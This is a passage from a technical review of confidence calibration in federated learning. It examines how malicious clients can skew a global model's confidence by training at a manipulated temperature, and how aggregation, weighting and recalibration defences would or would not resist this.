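The paper's own method, FLAME, does not need a held-out set. It estimates how uncertain each client's adapter weights are and averages the predictions of ten random versions of the adapter. FLAME reached an ECE of 6.4%, but this does not show that it is better calibrated than a model with a temperature fitted on held-out data, because FLAME was tested on 100 examples per client and the other model on 50. Sampling noise alone would make a perfectly calibrated model's ECE about 1.4 times as large on the smaller set, which is roughly the ratio between the two results.

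NLL does not have this bias, and it was lower with the held-out temperature, at 0.56 for FedALT and 0.53 for clients that had trained alone, compared with 0.79 for FLAME. Xiang and colleagues advise against comparing these figures directly because the test examples differ. Still, a simple temperature fitted on 50 labelled examples per client was competitive with a much more elaborate method.

A separate T for each client also worked better than a shared one, whose best ECE on held-out examples was 12.3%. But in the intrusion-detection study, the shared correction did better. Each personalised language model only had to be calibrated for its own client's task, whereas the intrusion detector had to work for the mix of attacks across the federation.

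## Experiments with honest clients: calibration during training and aggregation

Clients can also correct confidence while they train by adding a calibration penalty to their loss. The server can correct it when it combines the clients' models, for example by giving more weight to clients that seem reliable. None of the experiments below includes temperature manipulation, so this section's claims about manipulated clients are inferred from the published formulas.

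### A penalty in the client's loss

A simple penalty, called DCA, is the absolute signed error on a batch of training examples:

penalty = |accuracy − mean confidence|

The client multiplies it by a weight β and adds it to the usual loss. A variant, MDCA, compares each class's frequency with its mean probability. Both penalties come from central training, where the developer picks one β by hand. Chu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning*, proposed NUCFL, which gives each client m its own weight and recalculates it during training:

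βₘ = similarity(last global update, client m's update so far)

The similarity lies between 0 and 1 and can be, for instance, the cosine of the angle between the two updates. If a client's update resembles the global one, its data probably resemble the whole federation's, so calibrating on them should help the global model. A client with unusual data gets a weaker penalty and concentrates on accuracy. (Chu and colleagues once describe the rule the other way round, but their formula and experiments use this direction.)

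The NUCFL experiments used 50 clients, moderate label skew (α = 0.5) and 100 rounds of training. The table shows some of the CIFAR-100 results in percent, averaged over four random seeds. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently, and label smoothing trains the model towards probabilities slightly below 100%.

| Method | ECE, central training | ECE, FedAvg | Accuracy, FedAvg |
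|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.80 | 10.52 | 61.34 |
| Focal loss | 5.66 | 12.88 | 60.59 |
| Label smoothing | 5.59 | 15.61 | 59.35 |
| DCA, same β for all clients | 4.29 | 7.69 | 61.24 |
| NUCFL with DCA | – | 6.14 | 62.05 |
| FedCal | – | 8.80 | 61.34 |
| Server temperature | – | 8.22 | 61.34 |
| NUCFL and server temperature | – | 5.91 | 62.05 |

Focal loss and label smoothing slightly improved calibration in central training but worsened it in federated training, so a method's performance on pooled data does not reliably predict its performance on uneven clients. The DCA penalty improved calibration in both settings, and NUCFL lowered ECE further without reducing accuracy. With four other federated algorithms in place of FedAvg, the best version of NUCFL achieved an ECE 0.7 to 1.3 points lower than a uniform DCA penalty did.

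It is less clear that the similarity itself helps. Chu and colleagues chose the uniform β from 1, 5 and 10, whereas NUCFL's weights never exceed 1. NUCFL's penalty is therefore weaker as well as more selective, and a uniform β of 0.5 might have done equally well. They also tested the reversed rule by replacing each weight with its reciprocal, and ECE rose to 13.9%, worse than with no correction. But this change also made the penalty much stronger, because the reciprocal of a number below 1 is above 1 and becomes very large when the similarity is close to zero. Using one minus the similarity would have been a fairer test.

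NUCFL's advantage over the server's temperature should also be treated with some caution. The server fitted T on only 250 images, five from each client, which removed about a fifth of the calibration error. In Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, a server temperature removed more than four fifths. If the clients had also trained on these 250 images, the fitted T would have been too low.

The penalty has a related weakness because the client computes it on its training examples. If the model classifies all of them correctly, the penalty pushes its confidence towards 100% to match its accuracy. Severe skew also limits the gain. On MNIST, the best version of NUCFL cut ECE by about 60% at α = 0.5, from 1.89% to 0.74%, but only by about 16% at α = 0.05, from 6.22% to 5.20%.

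### What the penalty would do against a manipulation

A malicious client can leave out the calibration penalty, since the server doesn't see the client's loss. But the penalty still affects honest clients, which start each round from the manipulated global model. That model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy on their data, so the penalty makes them correct it more strongly than the ordinary loss alone would.

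The balance equation from the theory section gives a rough idea of how much this helps. In the same example, a quarter of the clients are at τ = 5, and the honest clients now add the DCA penalty with β = 0.5. The model's confidence on the harder inputs falls from 0.869 to about 0.796, close to the correct 0.80, while its confidence on the easier ones stays at 0.999. ECE falls from 5.9 points to about 2.6.

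The penalty fails on the easier inputs because it acts through the slope of the softmax. At probability p, the slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.11 at a confidence of 0.869 but 0.001 at 0.999. Once the manipulation has pushed the confidence close to 1, the penalty has almost no effect on the logit. Under-confidence is easier to correct, and with τ = 0.2 the same penalty would bring the signed error to zero.

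NUCFL would probably do somewhat worse than a fixed penalty of the same average strength. The last global update includes the malicious clients' contributions, so an honest client whose update counteracts them may be less similar to the global update and therefore receive a smaller penalty.

### Several heads for each client

In *Watch Your Head*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) correct confidence by retraining part of the network on each client after federated training. They divide the network into a feature extractor and a projection head, which consists of the last layers and turns features into logits. Their method is a form of personalisation that doesn't add a calibration penalty or change how the server combines models.

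They first looked for the cause of miscalibration. Federated CIFAR-10 models were more over-confident than a centrally trained one. Label skew made this much worse, especially when few clients took part in each round, whereas differences in the amount of data and the number of local passes over it mattered little. They then froze the feature extractor and let each client retrain the head on its own data. After one round, calibration error was lower than the central model's, so they identified a biased head as one of the main causes.

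Assembled Projection Heads (APH) makes several copies of the trained head and adds random noise to each. The client trains each copy on its own data, using a different learning rate for each, then averages the copies' predictions. Where the copies disagree, the average is less confident than the individual heads. The table shows accuracy and ECE in percent, with ten clients. ECE is averaged over the clients' own test sets.

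| Dataset | FedAvg accuracy | ECE | One retrained head: accuracy | ECE | APH accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.5 | 16.8 | 78.4 | 7.3 | 90.2 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 9.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.8 | 39.5 | 23.9 | 27.5 | 29.4 | 8.9 |

On CIFAR-100, retraining one head barely helped, but an ensemble of ten heads removed most of the error. Because the heads are small, ten of them added only 2.4% to the computation for each prediction in a 50-layer network, and 100 added 24.5%.

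Much of the gain comes from fitting each client's own mix of classes. A client whose photos are nearly all cats and dogs can achieve high accuracy by rarely predicting anything else. As the skew increased from α = 0.5 to α = 0.05, accuracy with APH rose from 76.3% to 94.7% and ECE fell from 10.6% to 1.5%. These figures don't measure how well one hospital's retrained model would work on another hospital's patients.

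APH gives an honest client some protection against temperature manipulation, because malicious clients take no part in the retraining. The client trains its heads at τ = 1 on its own labels, which should pull oversized logits back towards the right scale. This works only if the head still makes some mistakes on the client's training examples. The global model stays manipulated, so a new user without labelled data gets no benefit.

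### Weights from the client's own uncertainty

The remaining methods change how the server combines the clients' models. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026) gives more weight to clients whose models are less uncertain. It trains a network to recognise fidgety movements in five-second clips of infants. The absence of these movements between roughly two and five months of age is an early sign of cerebral palsy.

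 The data came from 36 typically developing infants, divided among three simulated clients.

To estimate uncertainty, a client runs its trained model 50 times on each validation clip, switching off a random part of the network each time, and averages the probabilities to get p. The entropy of the prediction is

H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. The client reports its mean entropy Hᵢ, and the server sets its weight in proportion to

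nᵢ / (Hᵢ + ε)

where nᵢ is its number of training examples and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A second version also uses the client's validation loss Lᵢ:

nᵢ / (1 + 0.25 · (Lᵢ + Hᵢ))

The gains over FedAvg were small. Across three ways of dividing the infants, FedAvg reached accuracies of 85.3%, 85.6% and 85.7%. The entropy weights gave 86.3%, 85.0% and 86.0%, and the version with validation loss gave 86.4%, 86.3% and 85.5%. Each version did worse than FedAvg on one of the three divisions. With 1,346 clips from 36 infants, differences of one point could easily be due to chance.

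*Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* reports accuracy and uncertainty but not calibration, and acknowledges that a model with low entropy may be over-confident and wrong. In its own results, for example, models that clients trained alone had lower average uncertainty than any of the federated models but were about seven to nine points less accurate.

### How entropy weights reward over-confidence

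Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, and every clip has an 80% chance of showing fidgety movements. The first client is honest and gives each clip a probability of 0.80. The second trains with a different τ. As in the earlier averaging example, the model is linear and the client reaches the minimum of its loss. The table uses the first published formula, with ε close to zero.

| τ of second client | Its probability | Its entropy | Its weight | Global probability, FedAvg | Global probability, entropy weights |
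|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.224 | 69% | 0.889 | 0.912 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 98% | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.569 | 0.684 | 42% | 0.697 | 0.715 |

With τ = 5, the manipulated client gets 98% of the weight and practically replaces the global model. It can report its true entropy, because its model is that certain. With τ = 0.2 it loses some weight, so the rule slightly dampens an under-confidence attack. The effect would be smaller if the client stopped training before it reached the minimum.

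Adding the validation loss removes most of this advantage. The over-confident client's loss is 1.39, against 0.50 for the honest client, because the loss heavily penalizes its confidence on the 20% of clips it gets wrong. Its weight under the second formula is 48%. Falsely reporting zero for both quantities would raise a client's weight to only 56%, whereas falsely reporting zero entropy under the first formula would give it nearly all the weight. The second formula is safer mainly because its weights always stay close to FedAvg's.

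In *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*, Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) use confidence to detect attackers. Each client calculates a score from its loss on its own training data and sends it to the server. A lower loss gives a higher score. The server sorts the scores into two clusters, discards the clients in the lower one and gives the remaining clients more weight if their scores are higher. They report better accuracy than existing defences against corrupted labels and falsified updates, with 25% to 75% of clients malicious.

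Their defence assumes that every attack makes a model less certain, which is false for τ above one. If an over-confident model classifies its training examples correctly, its larger logits lower its loss, so it gets a high score and extra weight. An under-confident client would tend to have a higher loss, and the server might discard it. The server might also discard an honest client with difficult data, because the procedure always forms two clusters unless all scores are equal. The defence also relies on clients to report their scores truthfully.

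### Weights from the density of logits

In federated distillation, clients send predictions on a shared set of unlabelled examples instead of model weights. The server combines the predictions into soft labels, and each client trains on those labels. A client with no foxes in its training data still has to output a prediction for a fox photo, and a plain average gives that prediction the same weight as one from a client trained on foxes.

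Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, reduce the weight of such guesses. Each client sets aside a fifth of its data and records which logits its model usually gives for each class it knows. It summarises them with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions with one for each class. For a shared example x, the client's weight is proportional to

density of its logits for x ^ s

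where s = 1 in the basic method and 0.25 in a smoothed version. Unusual logits have a low density, so the client has little influence on that example.

With 20 clients that each had only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, plain averaging reached 21.7% accuracy and the basic method 39.5%. With three classes per client, the smoothed version raised accuracy from 41.9% to 61.0%. The advantage disappeared as clients had more classes. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging was better once each client had at least 50 of the 100 classes. Kovalchuk and colleagues did not measure calibration.

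Manipulating the temperature would affect these weights in the opposite direction from entropy weights. Multiplying all logits by 5 spreads them out five times as far in each of the ten dimensions, which divides their density by 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Even with s = 0.25, the client's weight falls by a factor of about 56 relative to an otherwise identical honest client, so an over-confident client loses nearly all its influence.

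An under-confident client gains by the same factor. If it trains with τ = 0.2 and the only other client is honest, it gets 98% of the weight in the smoothed version, and the soft labels become under-confident too. The client also fits and uploads its own mixture, so it could falsify the densities without changing its training. Rescaling every client's logits to a common spread before computing densities would remove the effect of τ, but a client could still falsify its densities.

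### Combining predictions with the server's own data

A server with its own labelled examples can judge the combined model without having to trust any client's report. *Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space* (Hasan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this in a single round of communication. Each client sends several versions of its network, all plausible given its data, and the server averages their predictions to get one set of probabilities per client.

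The two standard ways to combine these probabilities across clients are a mixture, which averages them, and a product, which multiplies them, corrects for the prior and rescales the result to add up to one. The right choice depends on how much the clients' data overlap. Suppose there are five clients and two classes, and the correct probability is 0.80. If all five have similar data and output 0.80, the mixture is right, but the product counts them as five independent pieces of evidence and gives 0.999. If only one client has trained on this kind of input and the other four output 0.50, the product gives the correct 0.80 and the mixture gives only 0.56.

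Hasan and colleagues prove both patterns for idealised clients, which are calibrated on familiar inputs and undecided on all others. Real networks are often confident on unfamiliar inputs as well. The proposed method, β-Predictive Bayes, therefore lets data decide between the two rules:

log p = β · log(product) + (1 − β) · log(mixture)

The result must again be rescaled to sum to one. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in NUCFL. The server chooses the β that minimises NLL on its own labelled set, then trains a single network to imitate the combined predictions.

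In experiments with five clients on five image datasets, the method had the lowest ECE overall, followed by the single network trained to imitate it. The method's advantage over the mixture appeared when the data were very uneven, as the theory predicts. However, the server held 20% of the original training set (10,000 images for CIFAR-10). Few real servers have that much representative data, and one that does could also use it to fit a temperature.

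A manipulated client has limited influence on the mixture. If all five clients have similar data and one of them trains with τ = 5, its probability rises from 0.80 to 0.999, and the mixture rises to 0.84. No single client could raise the mixture above 0.84, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Averaging the weights of linear models would instead give 0.92. To correct the mixture, the server would choose β = 0, the least confident option that interpolation allows, and would still need a fitted temperature to lower 0.84 to 0.80. If the client trains with τ = 0.2, the mixture falls to 0.75, and a β of about 0.06 brings it back to 0.80.

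Koshibuchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *FedQCal*, also let the server's labelled examples decide, but they combine weights instead of predictions. ("Calibration" in their paper means fitting the clients' coefficients, not correcting confidence.) The server trains its own reference model on a small labelled set and gives each client two scores for how well its update agrees with the reference update. A client's coefficient is

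u · (agreement in direction) + v · (size of the change in that direction)

up to a fixed limit. The server chooses u and v by minimising NLL on the same labelled set. Koshibuchi and colleagues report better results than one round of FedAvg in most settings on three image datasets, and their method still helped with one labelled image per class.

The coefficients don't have to add up to one, so the server can shrink all updates if the combined model is over-confident. But u and v apply to every client, so if a manipulated update gets the same two scores as an honest one, the server cannot reduce the manipulated update's coefficient without also reducing the honest one's. One image per class is also too few to judge confidence. If the combined model classifies all these images correctly, minimising NLL favours ever higher confidence and may reinforce an over-confidence attack.

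Both of these methods check the result on the server's own data and need each client's model separately, so they don't work with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates. Entropy weights do work with it, because the server needs only sums, as in FedAvg, but they are also the weighting rule that an over-confident client exploits most easily.

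## Experiments with malicious clients during training

Lee and colleagues, who also described the temperature manipulation attack, appear to be the only researchers so far to have tested defences against it directly. They tried three robust aggregation rules, which act during training, and four recalibration methods, which act afterwards. Other researchers have built defences that assess clients by their models' outputs, but tested them against different attacks, so we can only infer from how these defences work what effect they would have on a manipulated temperature.

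### Three robust aggregation rules

Robust aggregation replaces FedAvg's average with a rule that limits how far malicious updates can move the global model. An update is a client's trained weights minus the global weights it started from, and the server can treat it as a vector with a direction and a length. The three rules below need each client's separate update, so they don't work with secure aggregation.

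FLTrust compares every update with one that the server computes itself. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean training set, called the root dataset, and train on it in each round as a client would. If gᵢ is client i's update and g₀ the server's, the client's trust score is

trustᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The cosine is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, so an update that points away from the server's gets no weight. The server then rescales all updates to the length of its own and averages them by trust:

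g = Σᵢ trustᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ trustᵢ

FLTrust used fewer than 100 root examples and kept the error rate on MNIST at 4%, even when 60% of the clients colluded in an attack designed against it. FedAvg had the same error rate without attackers. Cao and colleagues aimed to protect accuracy and block planted misclassifications, and the attacks they tested did not target confidence.

FoolsGold defends against an attacker who controls many client identities. It relies on the assumption that clients with a shared malicious goal send unusually similar updates. The server keeps a record of each client's past updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates repeatedly point in the same direction as another client's.

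MultiKrum looks for outliers within a round. If n clients send updates and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious, each update gets the score

sᵢ = sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest updates

The older Krum rule keeps only the update with the lowest score, while MultiKrum averages several low-scoring ones. Suppose five updates are single numbers, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and f is 1. Each update's score is then the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates, which gives 5, 2, 2, 5 and 85. MultiKrum might average 2 and 3. It would drop the 10 whether it came from an attacker or from the only client with fox photos.

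### What the rules did to accuracy and confidence

Lee and colleagues present the results in charts and describe them only in broad terms:

| Rule | Compares an update with | Accuracy | With τ above one | With τ below one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | The server's own update | Largely kept | Over-confidence reduced but not removed | Strong under-confidence |
| FoolsGold | Other clients' updates over time | Below about 50% | Still shifts towards over-confidence | Still shifts towards under-confidence |
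| MultiKrum | The nearest updates in the round | Below about 50% | Still shifts towards over-confidence | Still shifts towards under-confidence |

The paper does not name the dataset, but it is probably CIFAR-10, because the CIFAR-100 models stayed below 40% accuracy even without a defence. FedAvg with only honest clients reached 68.6% on CIFAR-10, so FoolsGold and MultiKrum probably lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more without stopping the manipulation.

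Uneven data can explain much of this loss. *SD-CSFL*, by Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, compared ten existing aggregation methods on unevenly split CIFAR-10 without any attacker, and only Krum clearly lost accuracy. A rule that keeps only typical updates discards what unusual clients have learned. FoolsGold has the opposite problem, since it can reduce the weight given to honest clients who send similar updates because their data is similar.

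The simulation was also a hard setting for both rules. Each client took part in only about ten of the 100 rounds, so FoolsGold had a short record of each one. With 13 malicious clients among the 50, two or more of the five clients in a round were malicious about 39% of the time. If MultiKrum allows for two malicious clients among five, each score depends on a single neighbour, which reveals little about the majority. Lee and colleagues used the settings that each rule's designers recommend. Including more clients in each round or adjusting the settings might preserve more accuracy.

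FLTrust's rescaling step may explain its uneven success, though this has not been tested. Over-confidence requires large logits, which build up through many long updates, and FLTrust shortens any update longer than the server's. Shortening updates doesn't prevent under-confidence, which only requires that logits stay small. FLTrust could also make an honestly trained model somewhat under-confident by slowing its training. Lee and colleagues compare FLTrust with FedAvg at the same τ. Comparing it with a run of FLTrust with only honest clients would show how much of the under-confidence comes from the rule.

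A server that can run FLTrust already has labelled examples, which it could also use to measure the signed error. About 100 representative examples are enough to detect a shift as large as the one at τ = 5 on CIFAR-10. The server's root examples affect the global model only through the weights and lengths of the clients' updates, so they are almost as good as held-out data for measuring the error. Lee and colleagues did not test FLTrust with a calibration check or a fitted temperature.

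### Why the direction of an update reveals little

A client with an unusual τ still trains on correct labels, and its loss still favours the right class, so most of its update is what an honest client would send. Training on corrupted labels makes the model learn a different task.

Lee and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by comparing an honest update with updates from several attacks, each after ten training steps. The last column of the table, calculated for this reference, gives the weight that FLTrust would assign to the client if three honest clients also took part and the server's own update pointed in exactly the same direction as the honest update.

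| Client's training | Cosine with the honest update | Weight under FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 25% |
| τ = 5 | 0.96 | 24% |
| τ = 0.2 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Labels shifted by two classes | 0.31 | 9% |
| Labels shifted by one class | 0.16 | 5% |
| Small random noise added | 0.04 | 1% |

(The text of their paper puts the lowest cosine for a changed temperature at about 0.93, but their chart shows 0.90.)

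In practice, a server compares clients that hold different data. Two honest clients, one with mostly cat photos and the other with mostly food photos, probably differ from each other much more than either would change under τ = 5. A threshold strict enough to exclude the manipulated client would then also exclude many honest ones.

The measurement may still understate what a server could detect late in training. Lee and colleagues don't report which global model the updates started from. Early in training, τ barely affects an update. Once training reaches the balance given by the equation in the theory section, honest and manipulated clients push each logit in opposite directions. Comparing updates in late rounds might therefore separate the two groups better, although differences in the clients' data could still hide the effect. Detection in these rounds may partly explain FLTrust's success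 against over-confidence.

Lee and colleagues also compared finished models, using the cosine between their logits and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar their internal features are. Five honest models with different random seeds had logit cosines of 0.84 to 0.87 and CKA values of 0.81 to 0.83 with each other. Manipulated models were about as similar to an honest model as the honest models were to each other, with cosines of at least 0.85 and CKA above roughly 0.8.

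This result is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems, because both measures ignore scale. The logits 2, 1 and 0 and the logits 10, 5 and 0 have a cosine of 1, although they give "cat" probabilities of 0.67 and 0.99. Changing the temperature changes the scale of the logits, so a check has to measure scale. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, the accuracy curves for all temperatures nearly overlapped over 100 rounds, but the signed errors moved apart in the expected directions. A server with suitable labelled examples could have seen the manipulation in those errors.

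### Recalibrating a manipulated model

In the second part of their test, Lee and colleagues fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning to manipulated global models, using 10, 50, 100, 250 or 500 held-out examples, and then measured the signed error. Temperature scaling helped most but did not consistently restore calibration to the level of an honest model. The other three methods improved little with more examples and in several cases increased the signed error.

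The result for temperature scaling is plausible, since no single T could correct both easy and hard inputs in the idealised calculation with a quarter of the clients at τ = 5. But signed error is a poor measure of recalibration because positive and negative errors cancel out. In the same calculation, the fitted T changed the signed error from −5.9 to +2.9 points, roughly halving its size, but reduced ECE only from 5.9 to 5.0. Lee and colleagues report neither ECE nor negative log-likelihood after recalibration, so the real improvement could be smaller than it appears in their charts.

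The results for the other three methods are harder to explain. If histogram binning works on the confidence in the predicted class, as its description implies, each bin's new confidence is its share of correct predictions. Mean confidence on the fitting examples then equals accuracy, so the signed error there is exactly zero. Isotonic regression has the same property because it also replaces confidences with group averages. Platt scaling has it too because its fitted intercept makes the mean probability match the share of correct predictions.

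On new examples from the same distribution, only sampling noise should remain. At 68% accuracy, its standard deviation is at most about √(0.22/n), or 15 percentage points with 10 fitting examples and 2 with 500. Temperature scaling has no intercept and is the only one of the four methods that can leave a systematic signed error on its own fitting data. It should therefore have had no advantage on this measure with 500 examples, but it came first.

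The cause must lie in the implementation or the data. One possible cause is the rescaling these methods apply after fitting each class separately. Suppose that binning gives 0.60 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.30 for "fox". Rescaling then lowers the confidence in "cat" to 0.50, even if 0.60 was correct. Fitting each class separately also requires more data, since 500 examples contain only about 50 of each class in CIFAR-10 and five in CIFAR-100.

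Another possible cause is a difference between the fitting and test examples. If the model is right on 80% of the fitting examples but 68% of the test examples, all three methods will leave it about 12 points over-confident. Empty bins could also matter, because a method has to give some output for confidences that did not occur in the fitting examples.

The paper does not specify the number of bins, the dataset used in this test or whether the methods treated each class separately. It links to an anonymised code repository, which should answer these questions. Until someone checks the code, the test is weak evidence that binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not repair a manipulated model.

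Temperature scaling also fails when the model makes no mistakes on the fitting set. If the test used the MNIST model, this would have happened with about 41% of the sets of ten examples and 1% of the sets of 50.

Lee and colleagues also object that the server would have to recalibrate repeatedly as the global model changes. But fitting one number takes little compute, and the server can reuse the same examples in every round.

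A more informative test would apply each repair to a model trained without manipulation and to a manipulated one, using the same examples, and report ECE and negative log-likelihood for both. Comparing the results would show which remaining errors come from the manipulation. Nobody outside Lee and colleagues' group seems to have repeated either part of their test. Their models were also small and trained for only 100 short rounds.

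### Filtering clients by reported confidence

As the previous section explained, the defence of Li and colleagues scores clients by their loss on their own training data. In this method, called Confidence-Aware Defense (CAD), an example with loss L in a problem with C classes gets a score of

score = exp(−W(½ · max(−2/e, (L − log C) / λ)))

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w · eʷ, and λ is a setting that controls how quickly the score responds to the loss. The score is 1 when the model gives the true class a probability of 1/C, as in blind guessing. It approaches zero for very large losses and can never exceed e, or about 2.72.

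The server uses each client's average score to decide whether to discard its model and how much weight to give it.

Li and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of training with 50 clients whose data was uneven (α = 0.5). In one attack, malicious clients shuffled their labels. In the other three, they falsified their updates while keeping them close to the honest ones. "Little is enough", for instance, shifts the average honest update by a small multiple of the spread of the honest updates. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for attackers who know the honest updates.

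| Malicious clients | Attack | FedAvg | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Little is enough | 49.8 | 69.7 |
| 25% | Shuffled labels | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| 50% | Little is enough | 12.9 | 64.4 |
| 50% | Shuffled labels | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| 75% | Little is enough | 10.6 | 56.8 |
| 75% | Shuffled labels | 50.5 | 57.7 |

CAD helped a lot against falsified updates, but only a little against shuffled labels until three quarters of the clients were malicious. In the detection tests, it identified most malicious clients after a few rounds. These attacks damage the model, so its loss rises and its score falls. The malicious clients apparently reported their scores truthfully.

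Changing the temperature does not affect the model's accuracy, and its effect on the score depends on λ, whose value Li and colleagues do not state. With ten classes and λ = 1, an example gets the maximum score once the true class has a probability of about 21%. Beyond that point, more confidence in correct answers does not raise the score, so clients' scores differ only on the examples they get wrong.

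Suppose three clients are each right on 80% of their training examples and get the maximum score for those examples. The honest client gives the true class a probability of 10% when it is wrong, the over-confident one 0.1% and the under-confident one 20%. Their scores per mistake are then 1.00, 0.40 and 2.00 respectively, and their average scores are 2.37, 2.25 and 2.57. The server would tend to discard the over-confident client but give the under-confident one extra weight.

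When λ is above about 3.1, the cap never applies to a ten-class problem. An over-confident client that classifies all its training examples correctly then keeps gaining as its confidence rises, which is the danger described in the previous section. CAD could therefore favour either kind of manipulated client, depending on λ and how many mistakes remain, so it would be a poor defence against this attack even if every client reported its true score.

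### Entropy scores on synthetic images

In SD-CSFL, a method by Alharbi and colleagues, the server scores each client's model instead of relying on self-reported scores. It runs the model on synthetic images and computes the average entropy of the predictions. The 14,523 images for CIFAR-10 came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, using prompts for exaggerated artistic versions of each class. The server draws a class-balanced sample from these images so that no class dominates the score.

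The server then ranks the clients by entropy and keeps only those in a middle band, which ran from the 30th to the 70th percentile in the main experiments. Clients outside the band have no influence on the round and do not receive the next global model, but they can return in a later round if their entropy falls inside it. In a variant, excluded clients receive the global model with a little noise added.

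Alharbi and colleagues simulated 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. Two attacks falsified updates to reduce accuracy, and three planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make the model output a class the attacker chose. The researchers report that their defence detected falsified updates up to 35% better than other defences and reduced backdoor success by 80%.

The protection was weaker on more uneven data (α = 0.5). For one backdoor attack, the trigger worked less than 20% of the time when 20% of the clients were malicious, but its success rate peaked at about 60% when 60% were. Scoring the clients took 19 seconds per round, compared with less than three seconds for the fastest clustering method and 142 seconds for the slowest distillation method.

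The detection rates that Alharbi and colleagues report don't fit the published rule. A band from the 30th to the 70th percentile always rejects about 60% of clients. If 40% of clients are malicious and the server rejects them all, the other 20% it rejects must be honest, which is a third of the honest group. The paper reports that the server caught every malicious client but rejected only 17% of the honest ones. With a wider band that rejects 25% of clients, it reports that the server caught 75% of the malicious ones, but those would be 30% of all clients, more than the band rejects in total. Either the experiments used a different rule, or the rates measure something else.

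SD-CSFL is more likely than the other defences in this section to detect a temperature manipulation, because entropy depends on the scale of the logits and the band has both a lower and an upper limit. In the cat example, the honest probabilities have an entropy of 0.83. A client that trains to the minimum of its loss would have an entropy of 0.04 with τ = 5 and 1.09 with τ = 0.2 (the maximum for three classes is 1.10). After a few local steps from a shared global model, the differences would be much smaller, and uneven data would also spread the honest clients' scores.

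If all malicious clients use the same τ, they fall on the same side of the ranking, and the server can reject all of them only if they make up no more than 30% of the clients. Lee and colleagues used 13 malicious clients out of 50 (26%), just below this limit. But with five clients per round, the rule keeps only the one with the median entropy. If τ cleanly separates malicious clients from honest ones, that client is honest in about 90% of the rounds. The global model would still learn from only one client per round, which is likely to reduce accuracy when data are uneven, as it did with Krum.

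Rejecting clients by their distance from the median might discard fewer honest updates. Alharbi and colleagues tried accepting only clients within half a standard deviation of the median. With 40% malicious clients and moderately uneven data, this rule rejected 93% of the malicious clients and 6% of the honest ones. On more uneven data, it rejected only 67% of the malicious clients and 18% of the honest ones.

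Entropy does not take accuracy into account, so it cannot show whether a model is calibrated. A client with easy data may be very certain and right. The score shows only that a client differs from the others in that round, so if most clients train with the same unusual τ, the honest ones become the outliers. The synthetic images are also deliberately unlike ordinary photos, so a shift in entropy on them may differ from the shift users experience. Alharbi and colleagues got slightly better accuracy with real held-out images, but a server with labelled real images could also measure the signed error.

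### Other recent defences

Several newer defences use signals other than the direction of an update. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) track each client's loss from round to round and look for stagnation or sudden jumps. They tested this on unevenly split MNIST against clients that manipulate their losses. A client that trains at an unusual temperature may show neither pattern, because it is still learning the task.

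*FedGuard* (2025) uses membership inference, which estimates whether a model saw a particular example during training. It targets settings where most clients are malicious and several attacks happen at once. It also notes that rules based on gradient similarity miss attacks that imitate honest updates. Membership inference often relies on a model's confidence, so changing the temperature could affect the result, but the direction and size of the effect would have to be tested.

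Most defences that aim at calibration address attacks at stages other than training. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) generates slightly altered inputs that a model still classifies correctly but with little confidence, and adds them to the training data. This may make a model less vulnerable to under-confidence attacks on its inputs. The method is not federated, and a malicious client could leave it out.

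Two other papers, *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) and *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026), protect the calibration phase against false reports. The second assumes that honest participants' models are fixed beforehand and explicitly excludes attacks that poison them, so it does not cover a global model that malicious clients have already made over-confident.

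Federated distillation seems a natural place to study manipulated temperatures, since it often uses a temperature already. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026) reviewed 51 studies of federated distillation. Seventeen used temperature scaling, almost always with a fixed value, and only 6% of the studies dealt with malicious clients. None measured how well an attack worked both with and without the proposed defence.

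## Experiments with malicious clients during recalibration

When clients supply the temperatures or bin counts for recalibration, a malicious client can falsify them too. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Byzantine-robust version of federated temperature fitting. The closest experiments come from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single confidence.

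### False temperatures and false counts

If 19 clients report T = 1.4 and one malicious client reports T = 20, the mean is 2.33, which lowers the confidence in the cat photo from 0.58 to 0.48. The median stays at 1.4 whatever the malicious client reports.

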